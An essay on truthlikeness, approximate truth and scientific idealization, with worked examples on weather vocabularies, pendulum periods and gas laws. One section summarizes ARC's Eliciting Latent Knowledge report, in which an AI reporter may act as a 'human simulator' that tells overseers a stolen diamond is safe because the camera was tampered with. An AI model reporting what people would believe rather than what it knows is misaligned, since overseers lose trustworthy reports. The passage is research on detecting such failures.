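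The calculation is right, but the ranking depends on the assumption about uncertainty. If the errors in p and q were the independent and equal ones instead, prediction 2 would fit about 23 times better, again in both pairs. A scientist can study the instruments to find out how their errors behave. But Eyre concedes that the ranking breaks down when predictions and observations are both exact, and sets that case aside as irrelevant to science. That case matters a great deal for a speaker who knows the exact answer, because the speaker has no measurement errors to judge by and would need another standard, such as how large an error in each quantity the asker can tolerate.

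### Natural properties

One defense of ordinary words is that they pick out real divisions in nature, while "minnesotan" groups days that have nothing in common. The philosopher David Armstrong held that only some words correspond to genuine properties and that we need developed science to find out which. On this view, a speaker should count only errors about genuine properties.

This is probably what most people feel is wrong with Miller's words, and the objection has some merit. Rain fills reservoirs, but it is hard to think of anything Minnesotan weather does beyond what heat, cold, rain and dryness do separately.

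However, Armstrong expected the best candidates to come from fundamental physics, such as mass, the property of being an electron, or something more abstruse. "Hot", "rainy" and "windy" won't be among them. Anyone who applied the view strictly would have to score a weather forecast by what it implied about particles. That seems no more helpful than answering a question about an election with the positions of atoms.

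The view also makes truthlikeness harder to estimate. Suppose someone learns only that the day is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, this shows that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", since the two forecasts differ only about rain. In Miller's vocabulary it doesn't show this, and if the day is also hot and windy, the second forecast is closer. So a person who doesn't know which properties are genuine can't use the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests looking for evidence about the properties themselves, such as whether they enter into causal relations, and weighting each vocabulary by how likely it is to be the right one.

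Even a complete list of natural properties might not settle which of two guesses is closer to the truth, because two natural quantities can rank the guesses differently. Suppose a car will cover 120 kilometres in two hours, at an average of 60 kilometres an hour. One passenger guesses an average of 48 kilometres an hour and another guesses 75. The lower guess is closer on speed, since it is off by 12 and the higher one by 15. But the higher guess is closer on journey time. It implies one hour and 36 minutes, which is 24 minutes too short, while the lower guess implies two and a half hours, which is 30 minutes too long. I doubt that speed is a more natural quantity than journey time.

 

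### Different propositions

Tichý and Oddie deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. They argue that if "minnesotan" is an abbreviation for "hot if and only if rainy", we should spell it out and count errors in the original words. If it isn't an abbreviation, Miller has described a second space of possibilities, and we need a reason to identify them with those in the first.

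They also offer a proof that the translation fails. Two possibilities are neighbours if they differ in only one feature. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours. Their translations, "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", differ in all three features, so they are not neighbours. If both translations picked out the same possibilities as the originals, the same pair would be both neighbours and not neighbours. So at least one of the translations is wrong.

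The proof is valid, but it assumes that a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours. Miller can reply that possibilities are neighbours only in our descriptions, not in the weather itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kit Fine has recently endorsed a similar response as part of a very different theory that uses truthmakers. A truthmaker is, roughly, the part of the world that makes a sentence true. Two sentences can be true in all the same circumstances but have different truthmakers, and so differ in meaning. In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude* (2019), Fine also defends Popper's old definition, though as a structural criterion rather than a substantive one.

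This response conflicts with intensionalism, the popular view that facts which obtain in the same possible worlds are the same fact (debated in Fine and Williamson 2026). If "minnesotan" means what Miller's definition says, an intensionalist has to accept that a day's being hot, rainy and windy is the same fact as its being hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Anyone who thinks these are different facts has to reject intensionalism, at least in this case.

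This view also has a stranger consequence. Two forecasters with the same evidence might predict "cold, rainy, windy" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan". If the day turns out hot, rainy and windy, the view implies that the first forecaster was close to the truth and the second was far from it, even though both would have packed the same clothes and faced the same weather. A similar problem arises in physics, where classical mechanics can be formulated with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities. The view implies that these formulations might not be about the same possibilities, which would surprise most physicists.

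### Letting the question decide

A more modest reply is that the question determines which vocabulary to use. A passenger who asks when the car will arrive cares about minutes, so 75 kilometres an hour is the better guess, while 48 is better for someone who asks how fast it will go. This is similar to Popper's suggestion about relevant problems.

The drawback is that there is no longer a single fact about which of two answers is closer to the truth. This is a serious loss for philosophers who wanted to use truthlikeness to show that science progresses regardless of anyone's interests. It matters much less to a speaker, because they are answering a particular person.

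But questions often leave the vocabulary open. A sailor and a farmer who ask "What will the weather be like?" probably want to know about different features. The psychology of concepts may narrow the choice. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property occupies a region in a space of qualities, and that anything between two points in the region also belongs to it. "Minnesotan" fails this test in the ordinary weather space, because a hot, dry day lies between a hot, rainy day and a cold, dry day, which are both minnesotan, but isn't minnesotan itself. "Rainy" fails it in Miller's space, so the test favors neither vocabulary without evidence about which space people use. Gärdenfors offers such evidence, some of it from language. If he is right, a speaker can usually assume that human askers don't think in minnesotan terms.

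This seems the best of the replies for a speaker's purposes, but it makes the standard for a simplified answer depend on the asker's concepts, which the speaker may not share.

### When the answerer has different concepts

Suppose an AI system represents the weather internally as hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and ranks possible forecasts by counting errors in those features. On a hot, rainy, windy day it will rank "cold, dry, still" above "cold, rainy, windy". An asker who wants to know about heat, rain and wind would be better off with the lower-ranked forecast, which is wrong only about heat, while the higher-ranked one is wrong about all three. This happens even though each forecast translates exactly between the two vocabularies.

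In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a harder case, in which nobody has a translation between the two vocabularies. They call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model of the world uses.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some of these forecasts, the camera shows the diamond safe in the vault only because a thief has tampered with it. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the video. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

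Christiano and colleagues explain what a correct answer would be by imagining that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

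A correct translation is then a function from the predictor's variables to the human's. In this example, the reporter checks each point for the diamond and works out which of the human's options that point belongs to. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works like this a *direct translator*. It gives the human's variables the values the human *should* believe, given what the predictor represents.

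The danger is that training produces a *human simulator*, a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. But both give the same answers in cases simple enough for people to check, so training on those cases alone doesn't guarantee a direct translator. The report found no method that would guarantee one in the worst case.

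The direct translator's answer about the diamond leaves out almost everything the predictor represents, but what it includes is true. We can judge it correct without measuring its distance from the truth, so Miller's objection doesn't affect this case as long as the asker's words have clear meanings in the situation.

A predictor's variables may not match human concepts. It might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast a society's long-run future without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more abstract versions of human concepts and may not be recognizable as concepts.

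For this reason they restrict themselves to what they call narrow questions. The asker must already understand the question, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened.

An AI might represent the world as constantly changing fields and be asked by someone whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if it has no concept of a lasting object, because "it's the same chair" is the human's explanation of why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, that explanation would be wrong, because the chair would look the same only because someone chose a matching one.

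In another example, tiny machines in a man's brain affect which number he gives when someone asks him for a random one. Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the explanation, since the asker has no more detailed explanation for it to contradict. But if the machines have replaced part of his brain and make him say "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, it would be wrong to say that he gave this answer because he learned it in school. In both examples, the test is whether the asker's explanation matches what caused the behavior they observed, and the explanation can leave out causes too fine for the asker's concepts.

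In the hardest example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model of the world includes viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way these people explain such outbreaks, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the guests might suspect it. Their report treats this as a borderline case, where the human concept is too poor to give definite answers, and wouldn't count a mistake about it as a failure.

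"Miasma was present" is still a risky answer. It may lead the guests to avoid crowded rooms during the next outbreak, which would help, but they may also waste effort getting rid of bad smells. A doctor in the same position could add that the illness passes from person to person, which is true and makes sense to people who have never heard of viruses.

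## A pendulum formula that is true within a margin

When an answer is a single number, a speaker can avoid much of the trouble over vocabulary by saying how far off the number may be. The formula that pupils learn for a pendulum is a good example. It gives the period, which is the time for one full swing there and back, as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, this comes to about 2.01 seconds. The formula ignores the size of the swing, although a wide swing takes longer than a narrow one.

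### How far off the formula is

Gravity pulls the bob back towards the middle with a strength proportional to sin θ, where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical. An equation with sin θ is hard to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. At 10 degrees, θ is only 0.5% larger than sin θ, but at 30 degrees it is 4.7% larger and at 90 degrees 57% larger. The replacement makes the pull too strong, so the formula gives a period that is too short.

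The exact period involves an integral with no simple solution, but it can also be written as a series. If α is the widest angle the pendulum reaches on each side, in radians, then

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + α²/16 + 11α⁴/3072 + …)

The term α²/16 comes from Daniel Bernoulli and was the first published correction, according to *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012). The table shows how much the real period exceeds the school formula's value, without and with Bernoulli's correction.

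| Swing to each side | Real period is longer than the school formula's by | With Bernoulli's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.19% | 0.0003% |
| 30° | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 60° | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| 90° | 18% | 2.3% |

A percentage error is ambiguous unless the writer states its base. The percentages above are relative to the formula's value. Relative to the real period, the error at 90 degrees is 15.3%, the figure given in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum oscillating beyond the small-angle regime*.

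An error of 0.2% is harmless to a pupil who times ten swings with a stopwatch, because it amounts to about 0.04 seconds. In a clock it would amount to nearly three minutes a day. A clockmaker can remove a steady error by shortening the pendulum slightly, but the error changes with the width of the swing. If the swing widens from 3 degrees to 3.5, the clock loses about five more seconds a day.

### Margin and range

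A claim about a quantity is approximately true if the value it gives is within a stated margin of the true value in every case in a stated range. The pendulum formula is approximately true within 0.2% for swings of up to 10 degrees, and within 2% for swings of up to 30 degrees but not for swings of up to 60 degrees.

Logicians have tried to extend the idea to sentences that don't give a value. In *On Approximate Truth*, Osherson and colleagues count a sentence as approximately true of one structure if it is exactly true of another structure that approximates the first. For example, the pendulum formula is exactly true of an imaginary pendulum that gravity pulls back in proportion to θ. This definition still requires an account of when one structure approximates another, which for the pendulum again means choosing a margin.

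Approximate truth differs from truthlikeness, which also rewards an answer for being informative. "A metre-long pendulum takes between a second and an hour to swing there and back" is true, and so true within any margin, but it is nearly useless. The difference matters to a speaker because someone who aimed only at approximate truth could always achieve it by being vague. Popper, however, used "truthlikeness" and "approximation to truth" for the same thing, as Johansson (2016) notes in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*.

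### The debate over scientific realism

Most philosophers who have written about approximate truth wanted to apply it to whole theories. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are right about the world, including things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Since few theories are exactly true, realists have "special need" of a notion of approximate truth, as Chakravartty (2006) puts it in *Truth and Representation in Science*. Their best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

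Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, objected that hardly any realists had defined approximate truth. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether an approximately true theory would make good predictions. On a definition in the spirit of Popper, a theory is approximately true if it has far more true consequences than false ones, but all the consequences that scientists have tested could still be false. Laudan wrote that the central theses of realism were "just so much mumbo-jumbo" until realists produced a coherent account of approximate truth.

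In a footnote, Laudan considered a definition by margins, on which a theory is approximately true if everything it implies about observable things is true or within a set interval of the true value. This definition would guarantee good predictions, but he pointed out that realists can't use it, because they also want to say that a theory's claims about unobservable things are approximately true.

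Laudan also argued that many successful theories had been wrong about what exists, and listed a dozen examples. One was the theory that light travels as waves in an invisible substance called the aether. Augustin Fresnel's version of this theory implied, surprisingly, that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and an experiment confirmed it, even though there is no aether. Laudan assumed that no realist would call a theory approximately true if its central terms referred to nothing, so he concluded that success is poor evidence of approximate truth.

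Some realists rejected that premise. In *In defense of convergent realism*, Hardin and Rosenberg (1982) argued that a theory could plausibly be approximately true even if its central terms don't refer to anything. This fits the aether theory fairly well, since light does behave like a wave in many ways. But it also makes approximate truth a vaguer notion, when Laudan wanted realists to make it more precise.

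Stathis Psillos gave a more selective reply in 1999, which Pizzochero (2025) summarizes in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*. Psillos observed that many of Laudan's examples came from immature sciences, which realists had never meant to defend. He added that some of the claims responsible for the success of abandoned theories survive in later ones. For instance, James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory kept Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light unchanged.

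The difficulty is picking out the right claims in advance. In *The Proliferation of Scientific Realisms*, Norton (2026) doubts that anyone can tell, when a theory is first proposed, which of its parts are indispensable to its success, and finds this hard even in retrospect.

In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd (1990) accepts that there is no general theory of approximate truth to match the one logicians have had for exact truth since the 1930s. He thinks realists can do without one if they say in which respects a particular theory was approximately true and show that those respects explain why scientists who relied on it succeeded.

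Boyd knows this can look contrived, because any consistent theory is approximately true in some respect. He compares it with evolutionary biology, where there is no general formula for how much natural selection and how much chance contributed to a given trait. Biologists work it out case by case, and their explanations have to fit independent findings from geology, genetics and other sciences. Boyd thinks realists' explanations can pass the same test.

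Thomas Weston developed a formal theory of approximate truth for statements about quantities. He thought the right quantities and sense of approximation depend on the subject, and that choosing them is partly empirical. So he and Boyd agree that no single margin suits every science.

In one of two later, more modest defences, Johansson argues that we can compare theories without a formal measure, just as people could tell that one country was richer than another before economists invented gross national product. The argument supports the judgement that Einstein's theory of gravity is closer to the truth than Newton's, but it doesn't really answer Laudan, who asked for a notion clear enough to show why approximately true theories succeed.

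Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, provides a measure, but mainly for single claims. He divides the gap between the claimed value and the best measured value by a scale that suits the problem, then subtracts the result from 1. A claim scores 0 if the gap equals or exceeds the scale. For example, if the scale is 100 metres, a claim that a 100-metre length is 90 metres scores 0.9.

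Romero assesses theories only by a selection of their testable consequences, so his measure is close to the definition in Laudan's footnote, except that it allows degrees. It makes approximate truth precise but leaves out the claims about unobservable things that realists most wanted to defend.

A speaker who knows the full answer has much less trouble picking out the right parts. Psillos and Boyd have to judge old theories by newer ones, which scientists at the time didn't have. The speaker, like someone looking back, can compare a simplified answer with the full one and say which parts are accurate and how accurate they are.

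### Right numbers and a wrong description

An answer can have very accurate numbers and still describe the wrong thing. Newton's theory of gravity is the standard example. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around it by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement. Einstein's general theory of relativity explains the rest.

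The error is numerically tiny, since Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century and 43 arcseconds is less than one part in ten million of the angle it covers. But the two theories describe gravity very differently. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on Mercury with a force. In general relativity, the Sun curves spacetime and Mercury follows the straightest path available, without any such force.

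Boyd describes Newtonian mechanics as approximately true in some respects and not in others. Its numerical predictions are accurate for bodies that move slowly compared with light, but its conception of space and time is unsound.

Whether an answer needs to be close in its numbers or in its description depends on what the asker wants. Newton's theory gives the numbers needed to predict the date of the next eclipse, but someone who wants to know what gravity is needs a description of it. The description also matters to someone who will reason about new cases. For example, clocks on satellites run at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground, partly because gravity is weaker in orbit, and describing gravity as a force between masses gives no reason to expect this.

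Numbers can be accurate by luck. In 1900 the physicist Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of particles bouncing off fixed ions. From this he calculated the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature. His theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units, while measurements give about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for a wide range of metals. For a long time physicists took this agreement as proof that he was right about electrons.

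Pizzochero explains why he wasn't. The ratio depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm them by one degree. By the later quantum theory, Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small and his heat capacity about 100 times too large. In the product, the two errors nearly cancel. (Drude also made a slip in his original calculation that doubled the result and brought it closer still to the measurements.)

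This is awkward for realists, because Drude's theory was successful and even referred to something real, yet got nearly everything about it wrong. It also matters to the person asking, who would be wrong by a factor of 100 if they used the theory to calculate the electrons' heat capacity, however well it had predicted the ratio.

A speaker can make such an answer worse by correcting only part of it. If a teacher corrects the speed in Drude's calculation but leaves the heat capacity alone, the predicted ratio rises about a hundredfold and ends up far from the measurements. Replacing one false part with a true one is safe only if the speaker knows that no other part was compensating for it.

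### How small errors grow

Weston warned realists that valid reasoning, which always leads from true premises to a true conclusion, may not lead from approximately true premises to an approximately true conclusion. His test was whether an inference is continuous, and many common inferences are not. An inference is continuous, roughly, if small enough errors in the premises can produce only small errors in the conclusion.

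Errors can become large even when each step is nearly right. Suppose a photocopier enlarges every page by 1%. "The copy is the same size as the original" is then approximately true, within 1%. But if someone copies the copy, and goes on until there have been 100 rounds, the last page is

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

times as wide as the first. To keep the final error below 10%, each copy would have to be accurate to slightly better than 0.1%.

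Combining errors doesn't always make the percentage error grow. If someone measures a field by laying down a metre stick 100 times, and the stick is 1% too long, the total is still only 1% out. This is because the stick's errors add up in proportion to the length of the field, while the photocopier's multiply. Errors that vary at random also accumulate less. If each copy were equally likely to be 1% too large or 1% too small, the last page would typically be about 10% out.

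Subtraction can increase the relative error more in one step than the photocopier does in many. If an accountant says that a company took in 100 million dollars and spent 99 million, each accurate to within 1%, the result could be anything from a loss of about 1 million to a profit of about 3 million. Both figures are approximately true, but the asker can't tell from them whether the company made money.

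The pendulum formula has a similar problem. It implies that two metre-long pendulums have the same period even if one swings 5 degrees to each side and the other 20, which is accurate to within 1%. An asker might reasonably infer that if the two start together, they will stay together. But after about 70 swings, a little over two minutes, they are moving in opposite directions.

An answer's margin therefore doesn't necessarily apply to what the asker calculates from it. Ideally, the speaker would find out what the asker wants to calculate and give a margin for that. If the speaker can't, it helps to warn about the most likely misuse, such as by adding "but don't expect two pendulums to keep in step".

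### Stating the margin and the range

On this account, a speaker should state the margin and the range. For the pendulum, the speaker could give the formula and add that it is right to within 2% as long as the pendulum swings no more than 30 degrees to each side. That addition makes the answer true rather than just approximately true.

The direction of the error is often worth stating as well. In an example of Johansson's, a bus leaves at 18.30, and "18.40" is closer to the truth than "19.00", but a passenger who believes either answer will miss the bus. "18.20" is just as wrong as "18.40", but a passenger who believes it only has to wait ten minutes.

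For the pendulum, the direction of the error is easy to state. Truncating the series at any point gives a period that is too short, according to *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007). The paper also gives an adjusted version that is always too long. A speaker can offer both numbers and say that the true period lies between them.

Norton objects that approximate truth is opaque, and the rule partly answers this objection. He uses the example of the Washington Monument. "The monument is approximately 560 feet tall" is clear enough, because one can take it to mean "within 10 feet". The true height, a little under 555 feet, is within that margin. "It is approximately true that the monument is a granite column on the Mall, 560 feet tall" is much less clear. It could mean that the height is slightly off, that the monument is only partly granite, or that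 it stands somewhere else in Washington.

According to Norton, the trouble with calling a theory approximately true is that we may not know where it is inaccurate. A cautious Newtonian in the nineteenth century might have called Newton's theory approximately true, but nobody yet knew where it would fail. A speaker who knows the full answer can say where a simplified answer is only approximate.

The rule stops working when a claim has no natural scale of error, and even some numerical claims lack one. If the temperature is 1°C and a forecaster predicted 2°C, the forecast was out by 100% in Celsius, about 5% in Fahrenheit and less than 0.4% in kelvins, because zero is a different temperature on each scale. Romero therefore rules out dividing by the measured value when a scale's zero is arbitrary. The forecaster can avoid the problem by saying "within a degree or two" instead of giving a percentage.

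Even when a quantity has a true zero, there may be more than one reasonable thing to compare an error with. The 43 arcseconds missing from Newton's prediction are a negligible part of Mercury's journey round the Sun, but they are about 7% of the slow turning of its orbit, and an astronomer who studies that turning would call the error serious.

An answer with several parts requires more choices. Romero compares two descriptions with two equally important parts each. The first is exactly right about one part and as wrong as the scale allows about the other. The second is wrong about both by 60% of the scale. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the first description scores 0.50 and the second 0.40. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the first still scores 0.50 but the second scores 0.64. Romero's theory leaves open which penalty is correct, so a report that an answer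 is "64% true" would mostly reflect the choice of penalty.

Many claims don't involve a quantity. "The First World War began because a young man shot an archduke" leaves out a great deal, but it makes no sense to call it correct to within 5%. Romero would leave such a claim without a value unless someone could break it into parts that evidence can test. He distinguishes having no value from scoring zero, since a claim may be good even though the method doesn't apply to it.

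Sometimes a speaker can reword a claim so that a margin of error can apply to it. No margin can apply to "a force pulls the planets towards the Sun", but one can apply to "the planets move almost exactly as if a force pulled them towards the Sun", because that claim is about how the planets move. The reworded claim is enough for predicting an eclipse, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what gravity is, because the difference between a force and curved spacetime can't be expressed as a percentage.

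## The ideal gas law and what can safely be misdescribed

The ideal gas law, like the school formula for a pendulum, gives slightly wrong numbers. But physicists derive it from a description of gases that is badly wrong. The law is

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant that is the same for every gas. The derivation treats molecules as points that take up no room and exert no forces on one another, so they bounce off the walls of the container but never off each other. In ordinary air, each molecule hits others billions of times a second.

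A margin of error shows how accurate the ideal gas law's predictions are, but it doesn't determine whether a speaker may say that gas molecules never collide.

### How far carbon dioxide departs from the law

In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published an equation that corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a represents the strength of the forces between molecules, and b represents the space the molecules take up, as Luo and Chua explain in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026). Both constants differ from gas to gas, and setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.640 L² bar/mol² and b is about 0.04267 L/mol. The table compares the two equations for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K (27°C).

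| Volume | Pressure by the ideal gas law | Pressure by van der Waals's equation | Ideal gas law is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.94 litres | 1.000 bar | 0.996 bar | 0.4% |
| 10 litres | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1.0% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

Van der Waals's equation is also an idealization, because it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. The last column therefore compares two models rather than a model with a measurement. But van der Waals's equation is the more accurate of the two and, unlike the ideal gas law, predicts that a gas can turn into a liquid.

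The errors from the two false assumptions partly cancel. At one litre, the molecules' volume raises the pressure by about 1.1 bar, and their attraction lowers it by about 3.6 bar. Correcting for both gives 22.4 bar. A teacher who corrected only for the molecules' volume would get 26.1 bar, which is less accurate than the ideal gas law's 24.9 bar. Drude's theory of metals also contained errors that partly cancelled.

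### Three reasons for allowing a false assumption

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg divided idealizations into three types: Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models. Each type has its own justification, according to *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014).

In 1985, Ernan McMullin described *Galilean idealization*, in which a scientist makes a false assumption because the problem is too hard without it. This is legitimate because someone can later remove the assumption. McMullin wrote that "the model can be improved by gradually adding back the complexities". On this view, the ideal gas law is a respectable first step because van der Waals could add back the size of the molecules and the forces between them.

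*Minimalist idealization* comes mainly from Michael Strevens. He holds that a good explanation contains only the factors that make a difference to the result, and that a model may distort everything else. These distortions don't need to be corrected later. On this view, an explanation of a gas at low pressure is better if it leaves out the forces between molecules, even for a physicist who could easily do the longer calculation.

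In the *multiple models* approach, a scientist uses models whose assumptions conflict, because no single model serves every purpose. For example, a physicist may treat air as separate particles to explain its pressure and as a smooth fluid to explain how sound travels through it. This works for someone who knows when to switch, but someone who asks a question and hears both descriptions may not know which one to reason from.

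For carbon dioxide at one litre per mole, the ideal gas law is still a fair first step by McMullin's standard, because the correction is available. But it is a poor explanation of the pressure by Strevens's standard, because the neglected forces change the answer by 11%. Strevens's standard seems the better starting point for a speaker, since someone who can't make the correction doesn't benefit from a physicist's ability to make it.

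### Strevens's elimination test

Strevens needs a way to tell which factors make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. List true statements about causes and laws of nature from which the result follows. Each step in the reasoning must correspond to a step in the causal process.
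2. Delete one statement from the list.
3. If the result still follows, leave the statement out.
4. If the result no longer follows, try a vaguer statement in its place, and keep the vaguest one that works.
5. Go on until nothing more can go and nothing can be vaguer. What remains on the list are the difference-makers.

Deleting a statement is different from denying it. In *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007), a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. Deleting gravity from the list of statements that explain the breaking means leaving its strength open, rather than supposing that there is no gravity. It then no longer follows that the jar breaks, because gravity might be strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. So gravity is a difference-maker, but its exact strength isn't, since the ball would also have hit the jar if gravity had been slightly stronger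 or weaker.

People often define a difference-maker as a factor without which the result wouldn't have happened. Strevens's test handles some cases that this definition gets wrong. Suppose the sultan's mother is standing by with a second cannonball in case the prince misses. The jar would then have broken without the prince's throw, even though his throw is what broke it. The throw is still a difference-maker by Strevens's test, because there is a list of true statements that entails the breaking without mentioning the mother, and the list no longer entails it if the throw is removed.

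The test also needs a limit on vagueness. In an example from Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. "Sam ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is vaguer than "Sam ate raw eggs" and predicts the vomiting just as well, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore requires that the processes a statement allows form a continuous range in physical terms. The vaguer statement fails this requirement because there is nothing in between being ill from eggs and being ill from vodka.

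### Molecular forces at low and high pressure

Suppose someone asks why halving the volume of carbon dioxide near atmospheric pressure doubles its pressure, to within 1%. A full explanation includes the number of molecules, the temperature of the gas, the laws of motion, the exact size of the molecules and the exact strength of the forces between them.

If we delete the statement about sizes and forces, the result no longer follows, because the forces might then be strong enough to turn the gas into a liquid. As with gravity and the jar, we have to replace the statement with a vaguer one, and it is enough to say that the sizes and forces are no greater than they really are. With the real values, van der Waals's equation gives a pressure 1.99 times as high when the volume is halved. With both at zero, the pressure exactly doubles, and any values in between give a result within 1% of doubling.

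So the exact strength of the forces makes no difference, but their weakness does. This fits the way Strevens interprets idealized explanations. According to Weatherson, he takes a claim that some quantity is zero to mean that it lies in a range that includes zero, and the width of the range depends on what the speaker is explaining. (The comparison is with calling Brazil triangular, a kind of loose speech that raises questions of its own.)

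At one litre per mole, halving the volume raises the pressure from 22.4 bar to 40.0 bar, a factor of 1.78 rather than 2. An explanation of that factor has to include the molecules' sizes and the forces between them. But if the asker only wants to know why squeezing the gas raises the pressure at all, the answer can still leave out the forces, because molecules in a smaller space hit the walls more often whether or not they attract each other.

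Physicists can show how the forces become negligible by writing the pressure as the ideal value plus a series of corrections, each of which comes from a more detailed account of the molecules. As Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out, the added terms become vanishingly small in the conditions where the ideal gas law works. For van der Waals's equation the series is

PV/nRT = 1 + (b − a/RT)/v + b²/v² + …

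where v is the volume per mole. For carbon dioxide at 300 K and 24.94 litres per mole, the first correction is about −0.004 and the second about 0.000003. At one litre they are about −0.1 and 0.002.

How often molecules collide is a poor guide to whether a model can leave the collisions out. Brian Weatherson's *Idealisations in Economics* (2004) discusses Strevens's example of a gas model that ignores them. Real molecules collide constantly, but this has little effect on pressure multiplied by volume, so the model can leave it out. Collisions do, however, greatly slow the spread of a gas. At 300 K, carbon dioxide molecules average about 380 metres a second, and without collisions they would cross a five-metre room in about a hundredth of a second. In still air, where they collide with other molecules, they take more than a week to spread that far.

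Collisions between molecules also help a disturbed gas settle to the even temperature and pressure that the ideal gas law requires. So even for pressure, these collisions are irrelevant only once the gas has settled.

In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens adds that idealizing a factor away is a forceful way to say that it is irrelevant. A physicist who reads that the molecules never collide knows that they do, and infers that collisions don't matter here. This works only for readers who already know the statement is false.

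### Idealizations that nobody can remove

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some idealizations are essential to an explanation, so scientists can't remove them as McMullin imagined, and can't always set them aside as distortions of irrelevant details. Their main evidence is *universality*, the fact that very different systems sometimes behave the same way on a large scale.

Just above 304 K, for example, no amount of pressure will separate carbon dioxide into a liquid and a vapour. Just below that temperature, the two can exist together, but their densities are nearly equal. As the temperature rises towards this critical point, the difference in density shrinks roughly as the temperature gap to the power 0.33. Other fluids follow the same rule, and the magnetism of some magnets fades in the same way, although magnets have little in common with gases. Van der Waals's equation gives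 a power of 0.5, so adding the sizes of molecules and the forces between them to the ideal gas law isn't enough to explain the pattern.

Physicists explain it with renormalization, a method that repeatedly averages over small-scale details and tracks what remains. The result depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, not on the details of the molecules. The calculations usually assume infinitely many molecules. With a finite number, the equations give a very steep change instead of a perfectly sharp one, so replacing the false number with the true one seems to destroy the explanation.

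Luo and Chua think later work has largely answered this worry about infinity. A large but finite number of molecules is enough to explain what anyone observes, so there is no need to assume an infinite number.

Universality is a more serious problem for Strevens's limit on vagueness. Renormalization closely resembles his elimination test, since it discards whatever makes no difference. But it gives the same explanation for magnets and fluids, which are physically very different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this satisfies his requirement of a continuous range. This matters less when a speaker is explaining one gas to one person, because the explanation doesn't need to cover magnets.

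Strevens accepts that some idealizations work by taking a limit. Genetic drift, for example, is the part of evolution that is due to chance. No single number in the usual models represents drift, so a biologist can't remove it by setting a number to zero. But drift gets weaker as the population grows. Suppose natural selection gives each animal in the next generation an independent 60% chance of having some trait. The share of animals with the trait will typically miss 60% by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, and by about 1.5 in a population of 1,000. No real population is infinite, but a biologist can use this trend to judge when drift is small enough to ignore.

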